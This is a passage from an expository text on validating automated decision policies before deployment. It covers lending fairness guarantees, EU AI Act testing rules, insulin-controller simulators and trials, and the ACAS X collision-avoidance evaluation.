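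The loan experiment used a well-known German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, each described by 20 features and labelled as a good or bad credit risk. A policy scored 1 for approving a good risk or refusing a bad one, and −1 otherwise. One of the constraints was the 80% rule, applied to men and women. RobinHood returned unfair policies no more often than the permitted error rate, and returned no solution when it had too little data. Its policies performed about as well as those of programs without the guarantee.

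This is good evidence for the mathematics but weak evidence about lending. The experiment could reward refusing a bad risk only because the file contains everyone's outcome. A real bank never finds out whether a person it refused would have defaulted. All 1,000 people in the file had received loans, so it leaves out anyone the German bank turned away.

The dataset is also small. Even if all 1,000 records went into the test for unequal approvals above, with 690 people coded as men and 310 as women, the margin of error would be about 5.3 points, while the acceptable policy is within the limit by only 3. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, traced the file to loans from 1973 to 1975 and found that one code covers both single men and women who are not single. Nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the file, so the experiment could not show whether a policy was fair to women.

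### Losses in the tail

Average profit can also hide the bank's risk of large losses. Suppose that under policy A, 8% of loans default and each default costs $9,000. Under policy B, which makes larger loans, only 2% default but each default costs $39,000. Each repaid loan earns $1,000 under either policy. Both policies average $200 in profit per loan, but the worst 5% of loans lose an average of $9,000 under A and $15,000 under B. Statisticians call this average over the worst outcomes the conditional value at risk.

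Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to bound such measures from another policy's records. They first estimate the probability that the candidate's return is at or below each value v:

F(v) = (1/n) × (sum of the importance weights of all trajectories with a return of v or less).

An analyst can compute the average, the median, the conditional value at risk or any other measure of the distribution from F. To allow for error, Chandak and colleagues choose several values of v and bound F at each, using the same cut-off inequality that Thomas and colleagues had developed for advertising. Because F can never decrease as v rises, these bounds also limit it between the chosen points. Together they form a band that contains all of F with, say, 95% confidence. The analyst then searches the band for the distribution that gives the worst value of the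 chosen measure.

Suppose the band for policy B allows the probability of a $39,000 loss to be as high as 3%. The worst 5% of loans could then lose an average of (0.03 × $39,000 − 0.02 × $1,000) / 0.05 = $23,000. Under the same distribution, the average loan would lose $200, whereas the estimate was a profit of $200. One band covers every measure at once, so the bank can check as many as it likes without the multiple comparisons problem.

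The method of Chandak and colleagues still requires the current policy's probabilities and adequate support, so a bank with a strict cutoff at 650 cannot use it to estimate tail risk for applicants below that score. The basic guarantee also assumes independent trajectories, but borrowers in the same recession are not independent, and 8,000 loans from one good year contain little information about a bad one. The bound therefore describes the risk of individual loans better than the risk that the bank will fail.

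### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 9 requires the provider, which is the bank if it builds its own system, to test the system before putting it into service. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't give numbers for them.

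This duty was to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed it to December 2, 2027, for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) gives these dates.

Article 60 allows a provider to test a listed system on real people before launch. The provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. In most countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. The provider must also register the test and have it overseen by qualified people who can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more.

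Article 61 requires informed consent. Before taking part, people must be told the purpose, duration and conditions of the test, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that they may refuse or leave at any time without disadvantage. Under Article 60, those who leave may also have their personal data deleted. The provider remains liable for any damage.

Lending doesn't fit these conditions well. The bank can reverse a refusal by approving the loan, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. Six or even twelve months is long enough to make decisions but usually too short to see who defaults. People who agree to let an experimental program judge them may also repay differently from those who decline, so the test results might not apply to ordinary applicants.

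### What a guarantee would prove in court

A Seldonian test closely matches the wording of Article 9, because the function g is a metric, δ is a probabilistic threshold, and the user sets both before the test. But a bank's test would match the wording just as well if it allowed a ratio of 0.5, so a regulator would still have to judge whether the numbers suit the purpose.

A lending policy that passes the test could still be unlawful. EU directives on race and sex prohibit neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A bound on approval rates is evidence about the disadvantage, but it can't show that the practice is necessary.

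A policy that passes the test could also break American law, where that law still recognises claims based on unequal effects. Courts often take a difference of two or three standard deviations as a sign of discrimination, so passing a strict test would help a bank on that measure. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result does not excuse an unfair step in the process. A policy could approve women at the required rate overall and still use a requirement that unlawfully excludes some of them. Applicants refused by a discriminatory policy can also sue even if the algorithm returned it by bad luck, because the law makes no allowance for a 5% chance of error.

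Under ECOA as the CFPB now interprets it, intention matters and effects alone don't, so the guarantee covers the wrong thing. The method could even create a new risk. One reason the CFPB gave for its rule was the concern that liability for unequal effects leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop their policies. A program that uses applicants' sex while searching for a policy does that, even if the finished policy doesn't use it. A lender would probably be safer using this information only to test the result, although the program would then return "No Solution Found" more often.

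## Insulin controllers tested on simulated patients

Past records are much less useful for testing an automatic insulin controller than for testing a lending policy, which a bank can run on old applications. A controller that sets a new dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Even if a patient's recorded doses agreed with the controller's 90% of the time, only about one day in 15 trillion would match throughout. Records from people who inject insulin a few times a day contain no five-minute dosing, so they also lack support for the controller's decisions.

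Developers of insulin controllers have relied instead on a model of the patient. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator in place of animal trials, which allowed a controller to go straight from simulation to human trials. Later trials on patients showed how reliable the simulator was.

### A dose every few minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must inject it or wear a pump. An automated insulin delivery system, often called an artificial pancreas, combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a controller. The controller is the policy that turns sensor readings into doses.

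Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts the wearer's glucose half an hour ahead. If it predicts a value between about 112 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it keeps the usual background dose. It gives more insulin above that range, less below it, and none if it predicts a value under 70, the usual threshold for low glucose. If it predicts a value over 180, it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. The wearer still has to enter meals.

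Insulin cannot be removed once the pump has delivered it, and it keeps lowering glucose for hours, so an overdose can be fatal. In guidance for developers of these systems, the FDA warns that a sensor may show glucose rising when it is falling, and that a controller acting on that reading could endanger the wearer's life. One bad calibration can also distort every reading for twelve hours.

### Three hundred simulated people

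Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator, known as UVA/Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its population of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. ("In silico" means on a computer.) All 300 share one set of equations, which track how glucose passes from the stomach through the gut into the blood, how the liver releases it, and how the brain and other tissues use it. The simulated people differ in the values of 26 parameters. The most important of these set how strongly insulin reduces the liver's release of glucose and how strongly it increases the tissues' uptake of glucose.

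A test repeats these steps:

1. The equations give the person's true blood glucose.
2. A model of the sensor turns this into a reading by adding a delay, a calibration error and noise.
3. The controller sees only the reading and chooses a dose.
4. A model of the pump delivers the dose in small steps, and the insulin passes slowly from under the skin into the blood.
5. The equations work out the effect of the insulin and of any meal.

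The simulated sensor errors need to match real ones in how they persist over time as well as in size. If the errors were independent, a controller could average nine readings and cut the typical error to a third. Real errors carry over from one reading to the next, and averaging cannot remove a calibration error that all the readings share.

Most earlier diabetes simulators predicted averages for a population, but a controller that suits the average patient may be dangerous for others. Among the simulated adults, one unit of insulin covers from 4.6 to 21.1 grams of carbohydrate, so a meal with 60 grams requires about 13 units in one adult and fewer than 3 in another.

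Engineers can also simulate accidents that would be unethical to stage with real patients. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its top speed of 150 units an hour and empties its whole reservoir. In a simulated patient who is very sensitive to insulin, glucose falls from 110 mg/dL to 70 in 37.5 minutes. By then the pump has delivered about 94 units, twice what an average simulated adult uses in a day. In one with very low sensitivity, glucose takes more than two hours to reach 70.

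In another test, Kovatchev and colleagues ran two kinds of controller on simulated patients through three days of meals. One reacted to how far glucose was from its target, how long it had been away and how fast it was changing. It gave too much insulin and caused low glucose a few hours after meals, as a similar controller had done in real patients. The other used a model of the body to predict the effects of possible doses and generally avoided these lows. But the second controller received information about the meals in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the first.

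### Equations in place of animals

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin controllers. In April it allowed a human trial of a controller that the researchers had tested for safety and effectiveness only in simulation.

Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 varied simulated people represent the differences between patients better than a small group of animals does. Simulation is also much faster than animal testing. According to the 2012 review *Diabetes Technology*, a simulated day takes less than two seconds, so simulating a year for all 300 people would take at most two and a half days.

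However, the simulated patients have only the mechanisms in the equations, whereas an animal has a complete metabolism, including mechanisms that nobody has described. Running the simulation for longer would not reveal a missing mechanism. Kovatchev and colleagues called simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials but "not a substitute" for them. They also warned against describing the simulator as FDA-approved, because the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments.

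### The lows that the simulator missed

Kovatchev and colleagues had checked the simulator against patient data. It reproduced the spread of correction factors (how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose) among children and adults with type 1 diabetes. It also reproduced glucose traces from children in a clinical trial and from experiments in which researchers deliberately lowered adults' glucose.

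The sensor model used readings from 56 sensors on 28 patients. The real errors were within 10 mg/dL 68.5% of the time, and the simulated errors 66.7%. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions, but this is limited evidence that they match, because a test with too little data would also find no difference.

Trials on patients then revealed a more serious error. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that low glucose was much more frequent in people using automatic controllers than in the simulated population. A developer who trusted the simulator would therefore have underestimated the main risk.

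In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) describe a new version of the simulator, which they had submitted to the FDA in 2013. It makes insulin act more strongly once glucose falls below a threshold, and adds glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. According to Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the revision also changed the simulated patients' dosing ratios to make glucose after meals more realistic. Visentin and colleagues found that the new version matched glucose traces from a clinical trial, but several of them had helped build and revise the simulator, so the check was not independent.

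Earlier versions of the UVA/Padova simulator treated every hour of the day alike. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. Real patients respond differently to insulin at different times, and their glucose often rises around dawn. Kovatchev and colleagues had left these changes out because too few measurements existed. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues added them in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), so developers could simulate a full day instead of a single meal.

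According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, researchers had fitted the 2008 version of the model to data from 204 healthy volunteers. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli noted in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (2016) that nobody had yet fitted it to data from people with type 1 diabetes. The model matched diabetic patients' overall results in the 2014 comparison without such a fit, but that match gives less assurance about any particular patient.

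*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that exercise is another gap. Suppose a controller calculates doses as if each unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. At 200 mg/dL, it gives 2.5 units to bring the person down to 100. If the person has been exercising and each unit lowers glucose by 60, the same dose brings them down to 50, which is dangerously low. To cover such cases, Resalat and colleagues built a separate simulated population using data from 20 patients who had exercised as well as eaten meals.

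### From one night in hospital to six months at home

The first trials after simulator testing took place in hospital. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports on 20 adults in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. Each spent two 22-hour periods in hospital, three to four weeks apart. The patients chose their own doses under a doctor's supervision in one period, and the controller chose the doses for 14.5 hours of the other. Overnight, episodes of low glucose fell from 23 to 5 with the controller, and time in the target range rose from 64% to 78%.

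Clarke, Anderson and colleagues (2009) found in *Closed-loop artificial pancreas using subcutaneous glucose sensing and insulin delivery* that the controller did about as well as the Virginia patients themselves after breakfast but was much better at preventing low blood sugar overnight.

Cobelli and colleagues designed the controller, tested it and obtained permission for the trials in less than six months, whereas animal trials take years. They concluded that simulation was a viable alternative to animals. The results support this for one controller under supervision, even though the simulator at the time produced too few episodes of low blood sugar.

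Insulin is well suited to small trials like this one because a sensor shows the effect of a dose within hours and staff can give glucose if something goes wrong. Sepsis researchers, by contrast, have to wait to see who survives. But a small trial provides little evidence about rare disasters. Twenty people under automatic control for 14.5 hours add up to about 12 days of use. If the controller caused one episode of severe low blood sugar per person every five years, the chance of one occurring during the trial would have been less than 1%.

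Control-IQ came from the same research programme in Virginia but uses a later algorithm, so it needed its own trial. Brown and colleagues published the main trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 112 people aged 14 or over to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor and pump without its automatic dosing, then followed both groups at home for six months.

*New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that people using Control-IQ raised their time in the target range of 70–180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%. All 168 participants completed the trial. After adjustment, the groups differed by 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Control-IQ also reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.88 percentage points, or about 13 minutes a day, compared with the control group. Nobody in either group had a severe low. One person using Control-IQ developed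 diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

The absence of severe lows is reassuring but doesn't show that the risk is negligible. The Control-IQ group used the system for a total of 56 person-years, which is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one severe low every 19 person-years. A rate of one every 20 person-years would be consistent with the trial, and among 9,451 users it would mean about 470 severe lows a year.

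Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, studied people who used the system after it went on sale in January 2020. Users kept automatic dosing on for a median of 94.2% of the time. But the researchers required more than twelve months of data after each person started, so they left out anyone who gave up the system sooner.

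Later randomised trials support the gain in time in range. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points. During the day, however, the reduction in time below 70 was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Evidence that is adequate to justify a study

US law sets a higher standard for selling a device than for testing it on people. To test a device with a serious potential for harm, a developer needs an investigational device exemption under Part 812 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. The application must report all previous clinical, animal and laboratory tests. The eCFR's *Report of prior investigations* (text in force in June 2026) requires this report to be "comprehensive and adequate to justify the proposed investigation" and to include unfavourable findings,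 even unpublished ones.

The FDA can refuse a trial if it has reason to believe the risks to participants outweigh the expected benefits to them and the importance of what would be learned. If it raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may begin once an ethics board has also approved it.

None of this requires proof that the new device is better than existing treatment, or even that it is no worse. The standard is close to "promising enough for a trial" in the hospital example. The evidence needed also depends on the proposed study, so simulation results that justify 22 hours in hospital may not justify six months at home.

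The FDA still lists FDA's *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications* (2012) as its final guidance on these systems. It isn't legally binding, and developers with good evidence can skip stages, but it sets out a usual order:

| Stage | Setting | What the developer needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Simulator or animals | The controller is safe enough for the planned study |
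| Early feasibility | Hospital, with staff ready to step in | It works as expected in a few people for a short time |
| Later feasibility | A hotel or diabetes camp, then less supervision | It copes with sensor errors, exercise and missed meals |
| Pivotal trial | Home, with the finished device | It is safe and effective for its intended users |
| After approval | Ordinary use | The results last |

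The FDA recommends that developers submit a simulator for review before relying on it. The simulator should model the variation between patients, the errors of the sensor and pump, and the delays in absorbing insulin and measuring glucose. Developers should also look for unsafe doses by testing every combination of the minimum, typical and maximum values of the adjustable settings, which makes 243 combinations for five settings. In feasibility studies, staff can enter false sensor readings to see whether the system still protects the patient.

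Marketing approval requires much more evidence than a first trial. The developer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA recommends comparing it with a sensor and pump that lack automatic control, and enrolling enough people to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect. The trial can be designed to show either that the new system is better or that it is worse by no more than a margin the developer has justified beforehand. A developer may also propose accepting somewhat higher average glucose in return for fewer episodes of low glucose.

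In its 2012 guidance, the FDA expected developers to apply for premarket approval, its most demanding route, but in December 2019 it authorised Control-IQ through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device whose risks it can manage with specific controls. The standard of reasonable assurance applies to both routes. In 2023 the FDA replaced its guidance on software in such applications, and it now generally expects developers of these systems to provide the higher of two levels of documentation.

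Another FDA guidance, from November 2023, concerns the credibility of computer models based on physical or physiological mechanisms. It does not cover stand-alone machine-learning models. The developer first states the question the model will help answer, then judges the risk of relying on the model by how much the decision depends on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Riskier uses call for stronger evidence that the model is credible.

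By this test, the FDA's decision in April 2008 was reasonable. It relied entirely on the simulator, but doctors at the bedside limited the harm an error could cause. If the agency had also let the developers skip the home trial, patients would have been alone, and often asleep, during the episodes of low blood sugar that the simulator failed to reproduce.

### Networks that imitate and programs that search

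Researchers have begun to test neural networks that imitate existing insulin controllers. In a 2024 trial by Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia, 15 adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel. A conventional controller set their insulin doses in one session and a neural network trained to reproduce its decisions set them in the other, with the order randomized. Their glucose was in the target range 87% of the time with the original controller and 86% with the network, and nobody had a serious adverse event.

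A learned policy that imitates an existing insulin controller is much easier to check before trial use than a new policy. An engineer can give the imitation and the original the same readings and compare their doses, without knowing what would have happened to a patient. This removes the problem of confounding, because the engineer can get the original controller's dose for any input. The engineer should also include readings from failing sensors, since ordinary records may contain few of them.

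The 2026 review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a comparison of two versions of AIDANET, a controller that doesn't need its user to announce meals. Pryor and colleagues replaced its algorithm with a network that takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. On past data, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% would be about three doses a day, so a developer would also need to know how much those doses differed.

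Six adults then used the network for a week in their ordinary lives. They did not announce meals, and their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time and below it 1.6% of the time. Six person-weeks are too few to show how often the network would cause severe low blood sugar.

Reinforcement-learning controllers learn their own dosing rule instead of copying one. Developers build and test most of them in the UVA/Padova simulator, according to *GUIDE* (2026). The deep-learning controller in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* is one example. Like the Seldonian insulin algorithm, these controllers have not yet been tested on real patients, which would reveal errors that simulation cannot.

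Using one simulator for both training and testing is risky because a program that searches for the highest score can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Low blood sugar was too rare in the 2008 version, so training in it would have penalized aggressive insulin doses too little, and a test in the same version would have rewarded those doses.

Keeping some simulated patients for the test only partly solves this. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses 18 simulated patients for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the test. If a controller would harm one person in ten, there is a 53% chance that six test patients would include nobody it would harm. A larger test group would make that unlikely, but its patients would still follow the same equations as the training patients, so a mechanism missing from the training patients would be missing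 from the test patients too.

The testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes other parts of the problem harder. Its program only recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patients may not follow, and it has no access to the parameters that determine how each patient responds to insulin. This is more realistic than giving a program direct control of a pump, although the physiology still comes from the UVA/Padova family of models.

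A stronger test would use a simulator that another team built from different equations. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, describes one from Cambridge that can simulate communication failures, unannounced meals and mistakes in counting carbohydrates. The two simulators might share some errors, but a controller could not pass both by exploiting a flaw in only one.

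### Changes approved in advance

A company could retrain a learned controller as data arrive from its users, but each new version would be a new candidate policy. The FDA can authorise such changes through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

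The 2012 guidance already allows something similar on a small scale. During a trial, a developer may adjust a controller's settings within an FDA-approved range without notifying the agency.

For an insulin controller, the plan might allow retraining once a year if the new version passes a fixed set of simulated emergencies and a comparison with the current version on recorded readings. The company would also have to limit the number of attempts, since each one gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. That limit would not help if the simulator misses the effect of exercise, because a version that gives too much insulin after exercise could pass every time. The company could therefore release each update to a few users first, monitor their sensor readings for low blood sugar, and restore the previous version if it became more common.

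## An aircraft collision-avoidance policy compared with its predecessor

An insulin simulator has to model the human body, which nobody fully understands. To test a system that keeps aircraft apart, engineers have to model how aircraft move, which conflicts arise and how pilots react. Only the aircraft's movement is much easier to model than the body. The current policy is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. The candidate is ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X.

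Importance weighting would not work here because TCAS II's rules are fixed, like the bank's cutoff, so the records contain no cases where it gave different advice in the same situation. But engineers can calculate where an aircraft would have gone after different advice, provided they are right about how the pilot would have responded.

### What TCAS II does

Mid-air collisions over the Grand Canyon in 1956, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 354 people. The last two convinced Congress that airliners needed a backup system on board to prevent collisions (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

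TCAS II locates nearby aircraft from their transponders' radio replies and extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming the pilot will react after five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. The instruction to the pilot, called a resolution advisory (an alert for short), is never a turn. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate so the aircraft don't both climb.

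Pilots don't always react as the rules assume. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb, and their plane collided with another whose crew was descending on TCAS's advice. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that fixing the rules after each accident can't make the system robust in general.

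TCAS II also raises many unnecessary alerts because it doesn't know what pilots and controllers intend. In more than four years of American monitoring, 51% of alerts came from aircraft flying by sight with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet. Planners intended to have aircraft fly closer together, which would make such alerts more frequent. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) add in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS II's rules are difficult to modify and don't easily accept new kinds of position data.

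### A cost for every outcome

Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a computer derive the rules for ACAS X from a probabilistic model and a set of penalties. The model gives the probability of each next state of two aircraft in conflict after each piece of advice, and allows for different delays before pilots respond. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening earlier advice.

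The computer then solves this equation for every state s:

J(s) = the smallest value, over all advice a, of [ cost of giving a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here J(s) is the expected future cost in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The computer starts at the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time, a method called dynamic programming.

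Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near collision is 0.2% without an alert and 0.02% with one, the expected penalty is 2 for staying silent and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for alerting, so the system should alert. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalty is 0.5 for staying silent and 1.1 for alerting, so it should wait. Engineers can make the system alert less often by raising the penalty for an alert, but this increases the risk of a near collision.

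The real problem had up to 10 million states. A desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Every second in flight, the system estimates which states the aircraft might be in and uses the table to choose its advice. The solution surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait and see which aircraft ends up higher, because early advice may turn out to be wrong.

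The collision-avoidance policy was optimised from a model and did not learn by trial and error, although the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center calls the method machine learning in *ACAS X*.

### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

In *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009) wrote that proving a collision-avoidance system robust before deployment requires simulated encounters. Near collisions are too rare for recordings alone to be enough.

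EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how this works. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners:

1. It collected radar tracks from 12 million flight hours over nine countries, nearly all from 2015 and 2016.
2. It selected close encounters and, where the data recorded a TCAS alert, removed the pilot's response from the track. Otherwise the model would have produced aircraft that were already avoiding each other.
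3. It sorted features such as miss distance, speed and changes of course into bins, and counted how often each combination occurred. The safety model used 22,876 encounters.
4. It drew millions of new encounters at random from those counts. It kept the horizontal miss distance below 500 feet, so that only the aircraft's altitudes decided whether they nearly collided.
5. It simulated the encounters without either system, with TCAS II and with ACAS Xa.

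A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The risk ratio is the chance of one with the system divided by the chance without it. The numerator includes near collisions that the system failed to prevent and those that it caused. Here is an invented example in which 2,000 encounters would be near collisions without any system:

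| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Not prevented | 70 | 40 |
| Caused by the system | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |
| Risk ratio | 100 / 2,000 = 5% | 80 / 2,000 = 4% |

The new system reduces the risk by a fifth but causes ten more near collisions, so evaluators need to look at both kinds.

Simulating both systems on the same encounters also makes the comparison more precise. With separate sets of encounters, the difference between 100 failures and 80 would have a standard error of about √(100 + 80) ≈ 13.4, and we could be only about 93% confident that the new system was better. But suppose both systems fail in the same 60 encounters, the old one alone fails in 40, and the new one alone fails in 20. If they were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur less than 1% of the time. EUROCONTROL used this kind of paired test, called McNemar's test,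 for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Fewer near collisions and fewer alerts

In the 2012 comparison by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the risk ratio was 0.0896 with TCAS and 0.0480 with ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. (The paper gives 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% is the share of the risk that remained.) These are the alert counts from the same comparison:

| Situation | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
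|---|---|---|---|
| Planned 500-foot separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Planned 1,000-foot separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
| All | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |

The paper reports an overall reduction of 40%, but the reduction calculated from its counts is 34%. ACAS X did worse near parallel runways because the model used to optimise it did not explicitly include approaches to parallel runways.

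Two features of this test may have favoured ACAS X. Over six rounds, the team ran each version through all its encounter models and recordings and then adjusted the policy, so the final version had been tuned on its test data. The recordings, from more than 100,000 real encounters, included only cases in which TCAS had alerted. Replaying them can show which of those alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not which alerts it would add in encounters where TCAS had not alerted.

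EUROCONTROL built a new encounter model and replayed recorded encounters in which either system would alert. It found smaller safety gains but a larger reduction in alerts:

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped but one pilot ignores alerts | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
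| Alerts in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters without a corrective alert | 2 of 86 | 13 of 86 |

ACAS Xa does better when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position, which explains the ranges. When both aircraft have a system and both pilots obey it, the two systems perform equally well overall, and about four of 2,280 near collisions remain with either. The safety gain therefore comes from encounters where the other aircraft is unequipped or a pilot doesn't follow the advice.

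A live trial could hardly have measured these differences, because near collisions are too rare. EUROCONTROL's encounters represent about 30 billion flight hours, with 3,835 near collisions if no aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. With TCAS II, about 188 of those (4.9%) remain, or roughly one in 160 million flight hours.

### Who required it to be better

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the programme, which aimed to improve on TCAS. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, prototype testing by June 2014 had focused on avoiding nuisance alerts and demonstrating a significantly better risk ratio.

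In 2015, SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, explicitly required ACAS Xa to reduce both the risk ratio and the number of alerts by at least 5%, and hoped for 25%. It also ruled out any increase in near collisions caused by the system. SESAR called these criteria potential "showstoppers", but wrote them to guide development and did not specify what approval would require.

EUROCONTROL used a weaker standard for approval, which required ACAS Xa to show no degradation on average and no serious degradation in any area. It therefore looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse than TCAS II. ACAS Xa met seven of SESAR's ten top-priority criteria at least partly, missed two at least partly, and showed no significant difference on the last. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting it.

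In terms of the hospital example, SESAR asked for "proven better" and EUROCONTROL for something close to "proven no worse", although "serious" is a judgement rather than a margin fixed beforehand. The judgement seems reasonable. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, the risk ratio rose by at most 0.1 percentage points when both pilots obeyed, but across all altitudes it fell by 1.8 points when one did not. If the 1.8-point fall also holds in that band, ACAS Xa is safer there when one pilot ignores the advice in more than about one encounter in 19 (EUROCONTROL says one in 18). EUROCONTROL's studies suggest that pilots ignore it more often than that.

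The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, in which a test aircraft with an ACAS X prototype would fly prearranged encounters with other test aircraft. The test would show whether the software worked on real equipment and whether pilots found the alerts acceptable, but a risk ratio can't be measured from a few staged encounters.

The American standards body RTCA published the industry standard, DO-385, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018), on October 2, 2018. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, published the equivalent ED-256, *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018), the same month. The FAA's technical standard for the equipment, TSO-C219, is dated February 28, 2020.

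European approval took longer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its terms of reference in December 2019 and a public proposal in May 2023, according to EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed airliners to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa from March 10, 2025. International standards had already accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative. Airlines don't have to replace TCAS II, so nobody had to show that ACAS Xa was enough better to justify the cost of switching.

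### Errors that more simulation can't remove

EUROCONTROL simulated nine million safety encounters, but they all came from a model based on 22,876 recorded ones. As with the insulin simulator, running more simulations can't correct errors in the model.

One of EUROCONTROL's results shows how misleading a model can be. In recorded encounters with unequipped aircraft, alerts led to vertical deviations of more than 300 feet 71 times with TCAS II and 99 times with ACAS Xa, an increase of 39%. A model of ordinary traffic, built by the same general method as the safety model, predicted a decrease of 31%, with more than 99% statistical confidence. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings. It can't check the safety model against recordings because there are too few real near collisions.

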